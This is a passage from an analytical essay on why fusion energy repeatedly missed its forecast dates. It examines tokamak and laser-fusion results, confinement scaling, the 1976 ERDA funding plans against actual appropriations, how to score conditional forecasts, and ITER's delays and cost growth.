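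Artsimovich invited physicists from Culham, Britain's fusion laboratory, to check. In 1969 they took a laser to Moscow and shone it through the plasma. Electrons scatter the light and shift its colour according to their speed, so the spread of colours shows how fast most of them are moving. A few fast electrons make little difference to the result. The British found that the Soviet team had been right.

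Wurzel and Hsu list an electron temperature of 1.05 keV and a confinement time of 3 milliseconds for T-3. Its triple product was 2 × 10¹⁶, 200 times that of Princeton's Model C stellarator in the same year. Princeton converted Model C into a tokamak in 1970.

There had been hints that the Bohm rate was not a law of nature. Ohkawa and Rostoker wrote in December 1967 that another ring-shaped design, the toroidal multipole, might hold plasma at least ten times longer than stellarators. They attributed the Bohm rate to turbulence, which suggested that a different field arrangement might reduce it. But no theory at the time could have predicted T-3's result. The confidence of the 1970s therefore rested on solid measurements that researchers poorly understood.

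### TFTR and JET

Two tokamaks, TFTR at Princeton and the larger JET in Europe, were the main test of that confidence. TFTR was meant to reach break-even (Q = 1). JET's founders aimed more loosely to approach the conditions in a reactor, though many people hoped it would reach Q = 1 as well.

| Machine | Hoped-for Q | Best Q | Date | Fusion power | Heating power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFTR | 1 | 0.28 | May 1994 | 9.3 MW | 34 MW |
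| JET | About 1 | 0.63 | October 1997 | 16 MW | 26 MW |

Dean says both machines reached conditions "approximating" break-even. That is fair for JET but generous for TFTR, which fell short by a factor of more than three. JET later released more energy in single experiments, 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023, by running for longer. Its Q in those experiments was 0.33 and 0.37, and the team was preparing for ITER rather than trying to set a record for gain.

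TFTR's designers extrapolated the physics rather well. When construction began in 1976, the best tokamak had a triple product of 3.2 × 10¹⁸, and TFTR eventually reached about 250 times that. Its Q fell short of break-even by a factor of three or four, which was small compared with the improvement the designers had attempted, but was still a miss for anyone who had promised Congress a date.

The main unforeseen problem, which experimenters found in 1981, was that confinement got worse as they added heating power. Earlier tokamaks had heated the plasma mostly with the current running through it, a method that becomes less effective as the plasma gets hotter, so researchers could not observe how a tokamak behaved under strong heating until they applied more heating power.

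### Fitting a curve to old machines

Because nobody could calculate turbulent losses, designers measured confinement in many tokamaks, fitted a formula to the results and extrapolated to the next machine. The formula behind ITER's design, which dates from 1998, is roughly:

τ ∝ I^0.93 × R^1.97 × n^0.41 × B^0.15 ÷ P^0.69

Here τ is the confinement time, I is the plasma current, R is the radius of the ring, n is the density, B is the magnetic field and P is the heating power. The full version also has terms for the shape of the plasma and the mass of the fuel nuclei. The exponents come from the fit, and no theory explains why the confinement time should rise as the 0.93 power of the current.

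The last term expresses the discouraging result of 1981. If operators double the heating power, the confinement time falls by 38 per cent, so the plasma holds only 24 per cent more heat. The most reliable way to compensate is to build a bigger machine with a larger current, which is why the designers of ITER made it so large. Wurzel and Hsu list a projected confinement time of 3.7 seconds for ITER, about seven times what JET achieved in its record experiment. Designers of SPARC, a smaller private tokamak, also used such fits to predict its gain.

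Past machines scatter around the fit by about 15 per cent, which sounds accurate enough. But Q becomes more sensitive to confinement as a plasma nears ignition. If x is the triple product as a fraction of the value needed for ignition, and radiation is ignored, then:

Q = 5x ÷ (1 − x)

Designers who aim for a Q of 10 need an x of two thirds. If confinement is 15 per cent worse than they expected, Q falls to 6.5, and if it is 15 per cent better, Q rises to 16. Near break-even, the same errors would move Q only between about 0.8 and 1.2, so TFTR's shortfall was well outside the ordinary scatter.

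Fermi could predict how a full-size pile would behave from small columns of graphite and uranium because neutrons in a pile almost never collide with one another. Each neutron behaves the same way in a small pile as in a large one, so k for the material stays the same. Only the leakage through the surface changes, and Fermi could calculate that. Particles in a plasma, by contrast, affect one another's motion through the fields they create. The leakage depends on the plasma's own size, current and temperature, so a large plasma's behavior can't be predicted from a small one in the same way.

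This also made learning slow. Fermi's team built as many as sixteen columns in two months, but TFTR took 18 years from the start of construction to its best Q. A new machine can also enter a regime that older ones never reached. The discovery of H-mode in 1982 was another example, though a welcome one, because confinement suddenly improved above a certain heating power. Researchers could not calculate that threshold from theory for over forty years. Lee (2026) reports in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* that physicists at EPFL, a Swiss university, have built a model that reliably predicts it.

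### The National Ignition Facility

The detailed computer simulations that guided laser fusion were also too optimistic. Kim Budil, director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that the early estimate of one kilojoule came from John Nuckolls, who started the laboratory's work on laser fusion. His simulations were one-dimensional, which means they treated the fuel as perfectly spherical throughout its collapse. The first successful shot used 2,000 kilojoules.

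By the time NIF opened in 2009, five years late, its scientists had far better simulations and were confident of ignition within two years, according to Physics Today's *Lawrence Livermore claims a milestone in laser fusion*. The ignition campaign formally ended in 2012 without coming close. Even in November 2013, with an improved design, a shot with 1.9 megajoules of laser energy released only 17 kilojoules of fusion energy, a Q of about 0.01.

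NIF has to squeeze its fuel capsule by a factor of 25 to 30, which is like shrinking a football to the size of a pea while keeping it round. According to Patel (2020), an uneven collapse turns less of the shell's kinetic energy into heat and makes the fuel harder to compress. It also mixes material from the capsule's outer layer into the hot centre, where that material radiates energy away. *Ignition at NIF*, a talk by researchers at the facility, lists growing ripples, mixing and poor symmetry as the main problems of the first design and reports that they interacted in complicated ways.

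These were all known kinds of problems. Designers had known for decades that small ripples grow during an implosion, which is one reason their estimate of the laser energy needed had already risen from a kilojoule to a megajoule. But they had tested their simulations mainly on much weaker lasers, and they underestimated how large the effects would be at NIF.

On 5 December 2022, 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, according to HDIAC, a US defence information centre. This was ten years after the campaign ended, but the physics difficulties did not explain the whole delay. The laboratory had also cut back its fusion shots after 2012 to make time for other weapons research. Better capsules and an increase in laser energy from 1.9 to 2.2 megajoules were central to the higher yields that followed, according to the American Institute of Physics.

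The record yield is 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, set on 7 April 2025. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that the shot repeated a design that had earlier produced 5 megajoules, and attributes the higher yield to a better target and better laser delivery. When small improvements to the same design can raise the yield by 70 per cent, the yield of an individual shot is hard to predict, even with a good simulation.

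The laboratory has since lowered the laser's maximum energy to 1.9 megajoules while it repairs worn optical equipment. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, Brunton (2026) calls the limit temporary. A planned upgrade to 2.6 megajoules is supposed to make yields above 30 megajoules possible, but this is another prediction for a laser energy that nobody has tried.

### Would the triple product have given a date?

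On paper, magnetic fusion had a record that forecasters could have extrapolated. Wurzel and Hsu have collected the triple products of past experiments, and from T-3 to TFTR the tokamak's record grew about 40,000-fold in 26 years:

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1974 | TFR (France) | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 1978 | Alcator A (MIT) | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C (MIT) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
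| 1991 | JET | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

On average it doubled every 1.7 years, faster than the number of transistors on a chip, which is usually said to double every two years. No tokamak has exceeded the 1995 figure in the 31 years since. Other magnetic designs have improved, but they started with much lower values. The best stellarator result in the collection, from Germany's Wendelstein 7-X in 2017, is 6.2 × 10¹⁹, which tokamaks had passed by 1984.

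Suppose a forecaster had drawn a line from T-3 to the latest record and extended it to 10²¹, nominally enough for break-even, and to 3 × 10²¹, the lowest value for ignition:

| Year of forecast | Average doubling time since 1969 | Predicted break-even | Predicted ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 0.9 years | 1983 | 1984 |
| 1984 | 1.2 years | 1988 | 1990 |
| 1995 | 1.7 years | 1995 | 1998 |

All six dates were wrong. Growth in the record had been slowing for years, and a cautious forecaster would have noticed by 1984. But even a forecaster who used only the slower pace of 1984 to 1995, when the record doubled about every four years, would have expected ignition in about 2003.

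The extrapolation helps explain the official forecasts. In 1979 American officials expected magnetic break-even in the mid-1980s, slightly later than the trend suggested. They could have reached that date honestly by extending the trend, though they may also have wanted to please Congress.

Some of these records also came at the wrong temperature for a high gain. Alcator C's plasma was at only 1.5 keV. TFTR's nuclei were at 43 keV, which is hotter than is useful, and its record shot had a Q of only 0.16. JET reached a Q of 0.63 with a triple product about 40 per cent lower. At NIF, a shot in August 2017 had a slightly higher triple product than the first shot to achieve a spreading burn, in August 2021, but released about 4 per cent of the energy. Part of the reason is that a burning capsule flies apart sooner, which shortens its confinement time.

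A forecaster would also have needed to know when the next machine would be built. The trend continued only while new tokamaks kept coming into operation. Nobody has yet finished a tokamak designed to outperform JET and TFTR, so the plateau since 1995 doesn't show that plasma performance has reached a limit.

### What forecasters could have known

| Difficulty | When people set power-plant dates, 1955–58 | When officials promised break-even, 1970–76 | When NIF opened, 2009 |
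|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale instabilities in pinches | Known to theorists | Known, with a partial remedy | Not relevant |
| Leakage at the Bohm rate | Suspected | Known, and tokamaks had beaten it | Not relevant |
| Worse confinement under strong heating | Unknown | Unknown until 1981 | Not relevant |
| Ripples, mixing and asymmetry in laser implosions | Lasers did not exist | Known in kind, badly underestimated | Known in kind, still underestimated |

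The 1950s forecasters who worked inside the fusion programmes have the weakest excuse. By 1955 physicists had published both Bohm's formula and the theory of the pinch instability. Bhabha may deserve more sympathy than Cockcroft, because the American, British and Soviet programmes kept most of their results secret until 1956 or later and he, unlike Cockcroft, had no access to their failures. Neither man could have known how long a solution would take, but the evidence supported the people in Geneva who refused to give a date.

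The officials who promised magnetic break-even have a better defence. Their machine failed mainly because of an effect that nobody had seen when they chose the design. They could have noticed that their data came from weakly heated plasmas and added a few years or a wide margin, but nobody could have told them whether the results would be better or worse than expected, and those from T-3 had just been better.

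NIF's scientists had less excuse, because they knew what could go wrong and had watched the estimate of the laser energy required rise a thousandfold. An outsider who knew that history would have doubted the two-year forecast, even without knowing anything about implosions. In 2002 Dean wrote that NIF aimed to ignite a pellet "some time after 2010", which was vague but turned out to be right.

Unforeseen physics therefore explains much of the failure to reach break-even in the 1970s and 1980s, and perhaps half of the delay at NIF. It doesn't explain why the tokamak record has stood since 1995. Paz-Soldan blames a lack of money, which fits that pause fairly well. The records of the 1990s came from machines that governments had started to build in the 1970s, and by the time those machines set their records, no larger one was under construction.

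## Would more money have met the dates?

The argument that fusion missed its dates for lack of money rests largely on a plan published in July 1976 by the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), then the US government's energy research agency. Robert Hirsch started the work and Stephen Dean chaired the task force. Later critics and defenders of fusion commented on the plan, including David Rose, Lawrence Lidsky, Robert Conn and Stacey.

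### The 1976 plan

ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) lists five things that would determine how fast fusion power developed: how much people thought they needed it, how high a priority the nation gave it, funding, physics results and engineering results. Other people would decide the first three, so the planners drew up five funding paths, which they called Logics, rather than commit to a single date.

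| Path | How the programme would run | First demonstration reactor | Cost from fiscal 1978 until it starts (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I, level of effort | Research at an arbitrary budget | Might never be built | Not given |
| Logic II, moderately expanding | New projects wait until money is available | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III, aggressive | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
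| Logic IV, accelerated | Many problems tackled in parallel | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V, maximum effective effort | Every reasonable request granted at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going slowly did not save money, because Logic II called for slightly less construction than Logic III but seven more years of spending on laboratories and staff. Only Logic V cost much more, because it involved building about twice as much.

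In Logic III, the reference case, the Princeton tokamak, TFTR, would start in mid-1981. A machine to test ignition or prototype a power reactor would follow in 1985. An Experimental Power Reactor, which would reliably produce net electricity, would follow in 1991, and the demonstration reactor in 1998. A separate facility would test materials and engineering from 1988.

This schedule left almost no time to learn from one machine before starting the next. Funding for the ignition machine would begin in 1979, two years before TFTR ran. Funding for the Experimental Power Reactor would begin in 1985, the year the ignition machine was due to start, and funding for the demonstration reactor in 1991, the year the Experimental Power Reactor was due.

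The planners knew that the physics results might be disappointing. In 1979 they would rate tokamak results as good, fair or poor, and the 1998 date assumed fair results. In their optimistic case, the demonstration reactor would run in 1995. In their pessimistic case, they would first build another large experiment using ordinary hydrogen, delaying the reactor to 2005. If the results were poor, they would reassess in 1982, and they gave no date for the reactor. All of these cases assumed Logic III's funding, so the plan allowed for a wait until 2005 or longer even if the government paid in full.

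### What Congress provided

For fiscal 1977, Congress appropriated $312 million, slightly more than the $304 million in Logic III. After that, appropriations fell below the Logic III levels. The table shows the appropriations listed by the Congressional Research Service, converted into 1978 dollars with that agency's inflation adjustment.

| Fiscal year | Logic III ($ million) | Logic II ($ million) | Actual ($ million) |
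|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 410 | 303 | 325 |
| 1980 | 521 | 329 | 297 |
| 1983 | 715 | 389 | 314 |
| 1986 | 794 | 506 | 231 |
| 1990 | 746 | 613 | 173 |
| 1995 | 1,041 | 600 | 168 |
| 1998 | 654 | 683 | 99 |
| Total, 1978–98 | 15,500 | 10,900 | 4,500 |

The programme therefore received about 29 per cent of what Logic III required. Its funding was above the Logic II level in 1978 and 1979 and below it from 1980 onwards.

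A chart based on these figures has circulated online for years. Its steep curves show the more expensive Logics, each ending in a working plant. Actual budgets run far below them, and below a flat line labelled "fusion never". Daily Kos' *1978 Proposal for fusion energy funding vs. actual* (2013) used such a comparison to blame "conservative policies going back to the Reagan administration". Budgets did fall steeply under Reagan, but after inflation they had peaked in 1977 and were already 11 per cent lower by 1981. In his first budget, Reagan asked for more money for fusion, $460 million, while cutting the request for renewable energy from $654 million to $242 million.

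The chart is accurate about the money, but it leaves out the planners' doubts. They wrote that a practical system "might never be built" at Logic I's pace, which is weaker than "never". The curves also show one date for each level of funding, without the optimistic and pessimistic cases or the possibility of poor results. A reader could easily conclude that the planners were promising a reactor by a set date for a given amount of funding.

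The budget line covers only American magnetic fusion. The US government also funded laser fusion from its defence budget ($131 million in 1978, according to *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*), and Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had their own large programmes.

Funding stayed low and no reactor arrived, as the lowest line projected, but that cannot show that money was the main obstacle. Someone who thought tokamaks would never make good power plants at any price would have predicted the same thing. Some people treat the line as a successful prediction, including the host of Idea Machines' *Fusion, Planning, Programs, and Politics with Stephen Dean*, who says the plan "accurately predicts" that fusion will never arrive if funding stays below a certain level.

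### The Act of 1980

Congress nearly made Logic III's date law. Representative Mike McCormack introduced a bill in the winter of 1979–80 that would have required an engineering test facility by 1987. The Department of Energy objected, and in February 1980 it asked a panel under Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories to consider the programme's pace. The panel reported in June that the country was ready to explore the engineering of fusion power, but with a more modest machine. The final bill, which Physics Today described as a compromise between McCormack's and one from Senator Paul Tsongas, moved the engineering machine to 1990, which the department considered reasonable. President Carter signed it on 7 October.

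The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act set goals without providing money. In the Act's last section, the U.S. Congress authorised only "such sums as are provided in the annual authorization Act", so the programme still needed approval for its budget every year. Dean later described the Act as calling for a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort, but its text contains no such total.

The Act's findings said that the budget would have to double within seven years, "without consideration of inflation". GAO took this to mean $788 million in 1988, regardless of inflation, while Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took it to mean doubling after inflation. Even on OTA's reading, the 1988 budget would have been about $600 million in 1978 dollars. That was close to Logic II's $572 million and well below Logic III's $879 million, although the Act kept a date near Logic III's.

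Congress had a reason to think the smaller sum would be enough. In 1979 the department estimated that a demonstration plant by 2000 would cost $11.9 billion from 1981 onwards, or about $9 billion in 1978 dollars. Logic III had called for about $14 billion of spending from 1981. Official estimates of the remaining cost had therefore fallen by more than a third in three years, before TFTR had started. Such a large change suggests that nobody knew the cost very precisely.

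The outgoing Carter administration prepared a 1982 budget in line with the Act. The incoming Reagan administration reduced it, and Congress appropriated about $451 million, less than the $493 million the Act had envisaged. The gap grew to $150 million in 1983. The department owed Congress a detailed management plan by January 1982 but had not delivered one by April 1983.

By then the department had dropped both of the Act's machines and planned a single engineering test reactor instead. It had also stopped work on a facility in Washington State for testing how materials withstand fusion neutrons. The department's research director told GAO that this facility would have provided the necessary data in three to five years, while the smaller neutron source at Livermore would need 500 to 2,000 years. This is one of the clearest cases of a lack of money delaying a power plant, because even successful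 plasma experiments could not have provided those data.

### The plans of the 1990s

Fusion's leaders kept planning for budgets they did not get. In March 1990 eight of them, including Dean, wrote an unofficial plan, *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990). They put the total cost of a demonstration reactor at $29 billion in 1990 dollars. Of that, $11 billion had already been spent, and the remaining $18 billion would pay for a plant by about 2020. They converted the 1976 plan's total to about $36 billion and said theirs was cheaper because other countries would share the work.

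| Plan | Demonstration plant | Funding it assumed | Funding that arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERDA's Logic III, 1976 | 1998 | $879 million in 1988 (1978 dollars) | $190 million |
| 1980 Act, as GAO read it | About 2000 | $788 million in 1988 | $335 million |
| Baldwin and colleagues, March 1990 | About 2020 | About $600 million a year by the mid-1990s (1990 dollars) | About $320 million in 1995 |
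| Official advisory committee, 1990 | 2025 | $620 million in 1996 | $244 million |
| Department of Energy's plan, 1995 | About 2025 | $366 million in 1996 | $244 million |

Under the 1995 plan, annual spending would have risen only slightly at first but reached $860 million in the early 2000s, according to the American Institute of Physics. Congress instead cut the budget by about a third.

Earlier still, in the late 1960s, Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy approved a plan to double the fusion budget between 1968 and 1973, then withdrew its approval because money was short. The programme won a large, rapid increase only once in this period, when an oil crisis helped its budget more than quadruple after inflation between 1974 and 1977. By 1990, anyone whose plan depended on rapid growth could have seen that Congress rarely funded such growth.

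### Why the money fell

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote in the *Executive Summary* (1987) of its fusion study that the change in the programme's fortunes had "not resulted from poor technical performance". It blamed the federal deficit and the public's loss of interest in developing new energy sources quickly. If Congress had instead cut the budget because fusion was failing, the lack of money would be partly a result of the difficulties it is supposed to explain.

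Other energy programmes support OTA's explanation. OTA's *Data for Figures* gives the department's civilian research budgets, without adjusting for inflation:

| Programme | 1981 ($ million) | 1987, estimated ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 394 | 341 | −13% |
| Fossil fuels | 821 | 451 | −45% |
| Energy conservation | 293 | 161 | −45% |
| Fission | 817 | 329 | −60% |
| Solar and other renewables | 711 | 146 | −79% |

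Federal spending on energy technology fell by about 80 per cent after inflation between 1978 and 1998, according to Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation's needs?*. Spending on magnetic fusion fell by less, at 70 per cent. Disappointing tokamak results cannot explain the wider cuts, which also affected solar power.

Disappointment still played some part, especially later. In 1984 the House Appropriations Committee expressed concern when officials said that practical fusion was 40 to 50 years away. In 1989 Congress noted that the date for commercial power kept moving further into the future. The Congressional Research Service thinks this realisation was a turning point, after which Congress stopped mentioning target dates and pushed the programme towards basic science.

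Budget cuts and delays made each other worse. The department cancelled the Act's demonstration plant for lack of money before it gave Congress the estimate of 40 to 50 years, and that estimate made the programme harder to defend. But dates had also slipped while budgets were rising. In 1974 officials moved the target date for the demonstration reactor from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s, and Congress responded by authorising more money.

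Dean's charge that the government was weak-willed therefore seems too harsh. The 1976 planners had listed the perceived need for fusion first among the factors that would set the pace. When oil became cheap again, the need seemed less urgent, and Congress behaved much as the planners had said it might.

### The same money, spread thinly

In 1978 dollars, Logic III included $9 billion for operating laboratories and experiments, $5.5 billion for construction and $1 billion for equipment. Congress provided $4.5 billion in total between 1978 and 1998, about half of the operating costs alone.

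A programme has to pay its staff and keep its machines running before it can build anything new. Those costs can take nearly all of a small, level budget, however many years it lasts. A large machine also needs several expensive years in a row. Under Logic III, $360 million would have gone to building the demonstration reactor in 1995, more than twice what the whole American programme received that year. The wartime atomic project could build its reactors and separation plants at the same time because it received its $1.9 billion within a few years.

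For the same reason, adding up the budgets since 1998 would not show that the United States had now paid for the plan. The federal fusion budget was $790 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy*. That is roughly $200 million in 1978 dollars, and even if the budget had been that large every year since 1998, the total would have reached only about $10 billion. The outlook for federal money is mixed. In April 2026 the Energy Department's agency for high-risk research committed a record $135 million to fusion over 18 months, while President Trump sought cuts elsewhere in the fusion budget, according to Axios' *Record fusion funding lands as Trump eyes cuts* (2026).

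World spending is harder to reconcile with the view that too little money caused the delays. OTA's figures for the American, Japanese and European programmes from 1980 to 1986 add up to about $4.7 billion in 1978 dollars, close to the $4.8 billion that Logic III required over the same seven years. If anything, the comparison understates the foreign effort, because the dollar was strong for much of that time and bought more work abroad.

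Under Logic III, an ignition machine would have been running by 1985. For about the same money, the three programmes together had three large tokamaks at roughly the same stage of development: TFTR in the United States, JET in Europe and JT-60 in Japan. None was designed to ignite. Building similar machines gave researchers useful comparisons, but it also meant paying three times for one step in the plan. The world as a whole had enough money in those years by Logic III's standard, but no single programme had enough to follow the plan alone.

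### The machine that Congress paid for

TFTR was the only new machine in the tokamak series that the government built, so it shows what happened when a machine was funded. Congress authorised it at $215 million in 1975, and by 1983 GAO put its cost at $314 million. It was due to start in mid-1981 and produced its first plasma in December 1982, a respectable delay of eighteen months for a machine of that size.

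TFTR fell short of its main purpose, which was to reach break-even (Q = 1). By 1987 the expected date for break-even had moved from 1986 to 1990. Baldwin and colleagues wrote in 1990 that TFTR's results with pure deuterium were equivalent to a Q of about 0.5 with tritium. When Princeton used tritium, the best Q was 0.28. Falling budgets may have delayed the tritium experiments, but they cannot easily explain why the plasma released less energy than expected.

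Logic III would probably also have run into the same problem as TFTR. The government would have committed to the ignition machine in 1979, so when the discouraging results came in 1981, engineers would already have been well into designing or building it based on older, more hopeful ones. They might have had to start again with a larger machine, though H-mode soon recovered much of the lost performance and might have made that unnecessary.

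A more cautious government would have waited for those results. The 1976 planners had estimated that putting off the choice of ignition machine until 1983 could delay the demonstration reactor to 2004. So even if Congress had paid in full and everything after 1983 had gone well, the planners' timetable suggests a plant in 2004 or 2005 rather than 1998.

It would probably have needed more than $15 billion as well. Later estimates for similar machines were much higher, even after inflation:

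| Machine | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor-scale test machine | $1.5 billion for the Experimental Power Reactor (1976) | About $5.1 billion for ITER (1989) |
| Demonstration reactor | $2.3 billion (1976) | $4 billion (1990) |
| Compact Ignition Tokamak | $0.4 billion (1987) | $0.8 billion (1990) |

All the figures are in 1990 dollars. Unlike ITER, the Experimental Power Reactor was supposed to produce net electricity, so the comparison makes the 1976 estimate look more accurate than it was. If the main machines had cost two or three times what the planners expected, Logic III's budget would have run out well before the demonstration reactor was finished.

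Projects that did get their money, such as the National Ignition Facility and ITER, have also missed their dates.

More money would probably have produced an ignition experiment by the 1990s, materials data decades earlier, and perhaps a first plant some time after 2005. But the evidence doesn't support the claim that Congress could have bought a working plant by 1998 for $15 billion.

### How to score a forecast when its condition fails

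Logic III's forecast of a demonstration reactor in 1998 depended on the money arriving and the results being at least fair. The money did not arrive, so the date should count as neither a hit nor a miss.

This rule protects supporters from blame, but it also prevents them from claiming credit. Dean can fairly say that events never tested the 1998 date. He cannot use the date as evidence that fusion would have worked, because an untested forecast is no evidence of the forecaster's skill. Even a long series of forecasts cannot establish a record of accuracy if their conditions are never met.

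People who use such forecasts usually want to know whether a plant will exist, and for that they also need the chance that the condition will be met:

chance of a plant = (chance of the money × chance of a plant with it) + (chance of no money × chance of a plant without it)

Suppose a forecaster in 1995 gave a 70 per cent chance of a demonstration plant by 2025 if Congress paid for the department's plan, and practically no chance otherwise. Fusion's planners had asked for rapid growth in funding about five times since the late 1960s and received it once, so the forecaster could reasonably have put the chance of funding at one in five. The overall chance of a plant by 2025 would then have been 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 per cent. A newspaper that left out the condition and reported "70 per cent by 2025" would have overstated the chance fivefold.

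The Brier score shows the difference. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score is zero. No plant existed by the end of 2025, so the 14 per cent forecast scores 0.02 and the unconditional 70 per cent forecast scores 0.49. The forecast of a one in five chance that the money would come, scored separately, gets 0.04. The conditional 70 per cent forecast cannot be scored because the money did not come.

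The 1995 presidential panel came close to this method by saying that it did not expect Congress to pay for the 2025 plant. The 1976 planners followed part of it by listing the funding needed each year, which makes it easy to check that the money was not provided, but they did not estimate how likely Congress was to provide it.

Some forecasts in a plan can be judged even if the plan's funding condition was not met. Congress funded TFTR, so its predicted start date and the later predicted dates for break-even can be compared with what happened, with some allowance for budget cuts while it was running. TFTR started eighteen months late and never broke even.

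## Did the choice of large, shared machines cause the delay?

ITER is the best test of this explanation because governments agreed to pay for it, and most have kept paying. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating (a Q of 10) for 400 seconds at a time, but it will not generate electricity. Its volume is nearly ten times that of the largest existing tokamak.

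### Twenty-two years to a treaty

The Soviet Union, the United States, Europe and Japan began sketching a shared tokamak at workshops in Vienna in 1978. *Project Genesis and Evolution* (Spears, Casci and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of ITER's engineering handbook, reports that the workshops drifted because they lacked a single management and a clear goal. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an international fusion project to President Reagan at their Geneva summit in November 1985, according to ITER's *History*. Joint design work began in 1988. By the end of 1990 the partners had a concept with a ring six metres in radius, which they expected to cost about $6 billion to build, including contingency and research.

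They then took a year and a half to choose where the design team would work and to sign an agreement. San Diego, Garching in Germany and Naka in Japan had all offered a site, so the partners split the team between the three, roughly eight time zones apart. The team had almost no money of its own, because each partner controlled its own research budget. Its first director, Paul-Henri Rebut, doubted that the 1990 concept could meet its goals and enlarged the ring to 7.7 metres. He resigned in 1994, mainly because of disputes with the partners over who should manage the work.

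The final design of 1998 had a ring of 8.1 metres and a direct cost of $7.2 billion, about 40 per cent more than the 1990 concept after inflation. Europhysics News (1998) reported that the partners judged it technically sound and likely to succeed but too expensive to build. The partners had already asked for cheaper options at American urging, and in July 1998 they told the designers to halve the direct cost and aim for a Q of at least 10 instead of ignition. Congress still would not support construction, and the United States withdrew later that year.

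In October 1999 the team settled on a ring of 6.2 metres. Spears and colleagues write in ITER's own handbook that it had taken twelve years to get back to where Europe's designers had been in 1988, and that aiming for the larger machine had "set fusion's development back more than a decade". That judgement may be too harsh, because during those years the partners built large prototypes of the magnets and the vessel, and nearly all of that research still applied to the smaller design.

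The partners approved the design in 2001 and then argued over which country would host the machine. They chose Cadarache in southern France in June 2005. China, India and South Korea joined the project, and the United States rejoined, before the seven members signed the treaty in November 2006. The treaty took effect in October 2007.

### Always about ten years from starting

| Schedule | First operation | Years away | Deuterium-tritium operation |
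|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | About 2008 | 12 | – |
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 | 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 | 2039 |

Fusion Program Notes' *ITER Costs* (1996) assumed that construction would begin in 1998 and take about ten years, which put ITER's first operation at about 2008. Over the next 28 years, that date moved 26 years later. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives the original target as 2018, but officials adopted that date after the 2006 schedule and before the 2010 one.

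ITER's latest delay looks worse than it is because the "first plasma" planned for 2025 was to be only a brief test at less than one per cent of full current, followed by years of further assembly. Under the 2024 schedule, ITER will start with a more complete machine and go straight into 27 months of research. The target date for full magnetic energy has slipped three years to 2036, and the date for deuterium-tritium operation has slipped four years to 2039, according to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024).

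Nobody knows exactly what ITER costs. Europe covers 45.6 per cent and the other six members 9.1 per cent each, but the members mostly contribute finished components rather than money, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In 2006 they expected construction to cost about €5 billion. A common estimate is now €22 billion, perhaps three times the 2006 figure after adjusting for inflation. ITER's *New baseline to prioritize robust start to exploitation* reported that the 2024 schedule added €5 billion, a figure the members were still reviewing at the time. In 2018 a US Department of Energy official put the total at $65 billion, which ITER disputes.

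### Why the parts came late

The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will surround the plasma, shows how sharing slowed the work. It has nine sectors, each more than 14 metres high and 440 tonnes in weight, which have to match to within a few millimetres. Every member wanted its own industry to gain experience, so Europe took seven sectors and South Korea two, although a single manufacturer could have learned from the first sector and built the rest faster. Korea took over two of Europe's sectors in 2016 and delivered its last in November 2024. Europe's last arrived in October 2026, sixteen years after manufacturing began, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

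Some of the parts that did arrive were faulty. Crews lowered the first section of the machine into its pit in May 2022. Engineers then found that the edges of some vessel sectors were too uneven to weld reliably and that cooling pipes on the thermal shields had cracked. In 2023 crews lifted the section out for repair. The French nuclear regulator had meanwhile withheld permission to start welding the vessel together, partly because it wanted more evidence about radiation shielding.

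The pandemic closed factories and held up shipping and inspections, but it can't account for most of the delay. By October 2020, only months into the pandemic, ITER had publicly admitted that it would miss its 2025 date. Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun* reports that its director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, later called the planning "too optimistic" and said that people could have foreseen some of the difficulties better. Yet in November 2017, a year after adopting the 2025 date, the ITER Council had concluded that the project "remains on track for success" (Fusion Program Notes' *ITER Update* (2017)).

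Cutting the price in 2001 also led to delays and extra expense later. The designers had given the inner wall flat facets instead of curves to save on manufacturing. In 2007 they went back to a curved wall because the heat would be more intense than they had calculated, and the wall became much more expensive.

Assembly has gone better since 2024. On 25 and 26 November 2026, crews lowered the seventh of nine sector modules between two others, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. That put the work about six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two should be in place by mid-2027, and crews will then have to weld all nine together. In June 2026 the regulator agreed to exempt the vessel from the French rules that apply a European law on pressure equipment, which will save time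 and money (ITER (2026)).

Being six months ahead two years into a ten-year schedule is weak evidence that the project will meet its 2034 date, especially after the assurances of 2017. The arrival of the last large component at the site is a better reason for confidence, because late deliveries of such components can no longer delay the work.

### Steps in a row and steps side by side

A programme that builds one machine after another will usually finish late even if each machine is fairly likely to be on time. The 1976 plan needed four in succession. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being on time, the chance that all four are is:

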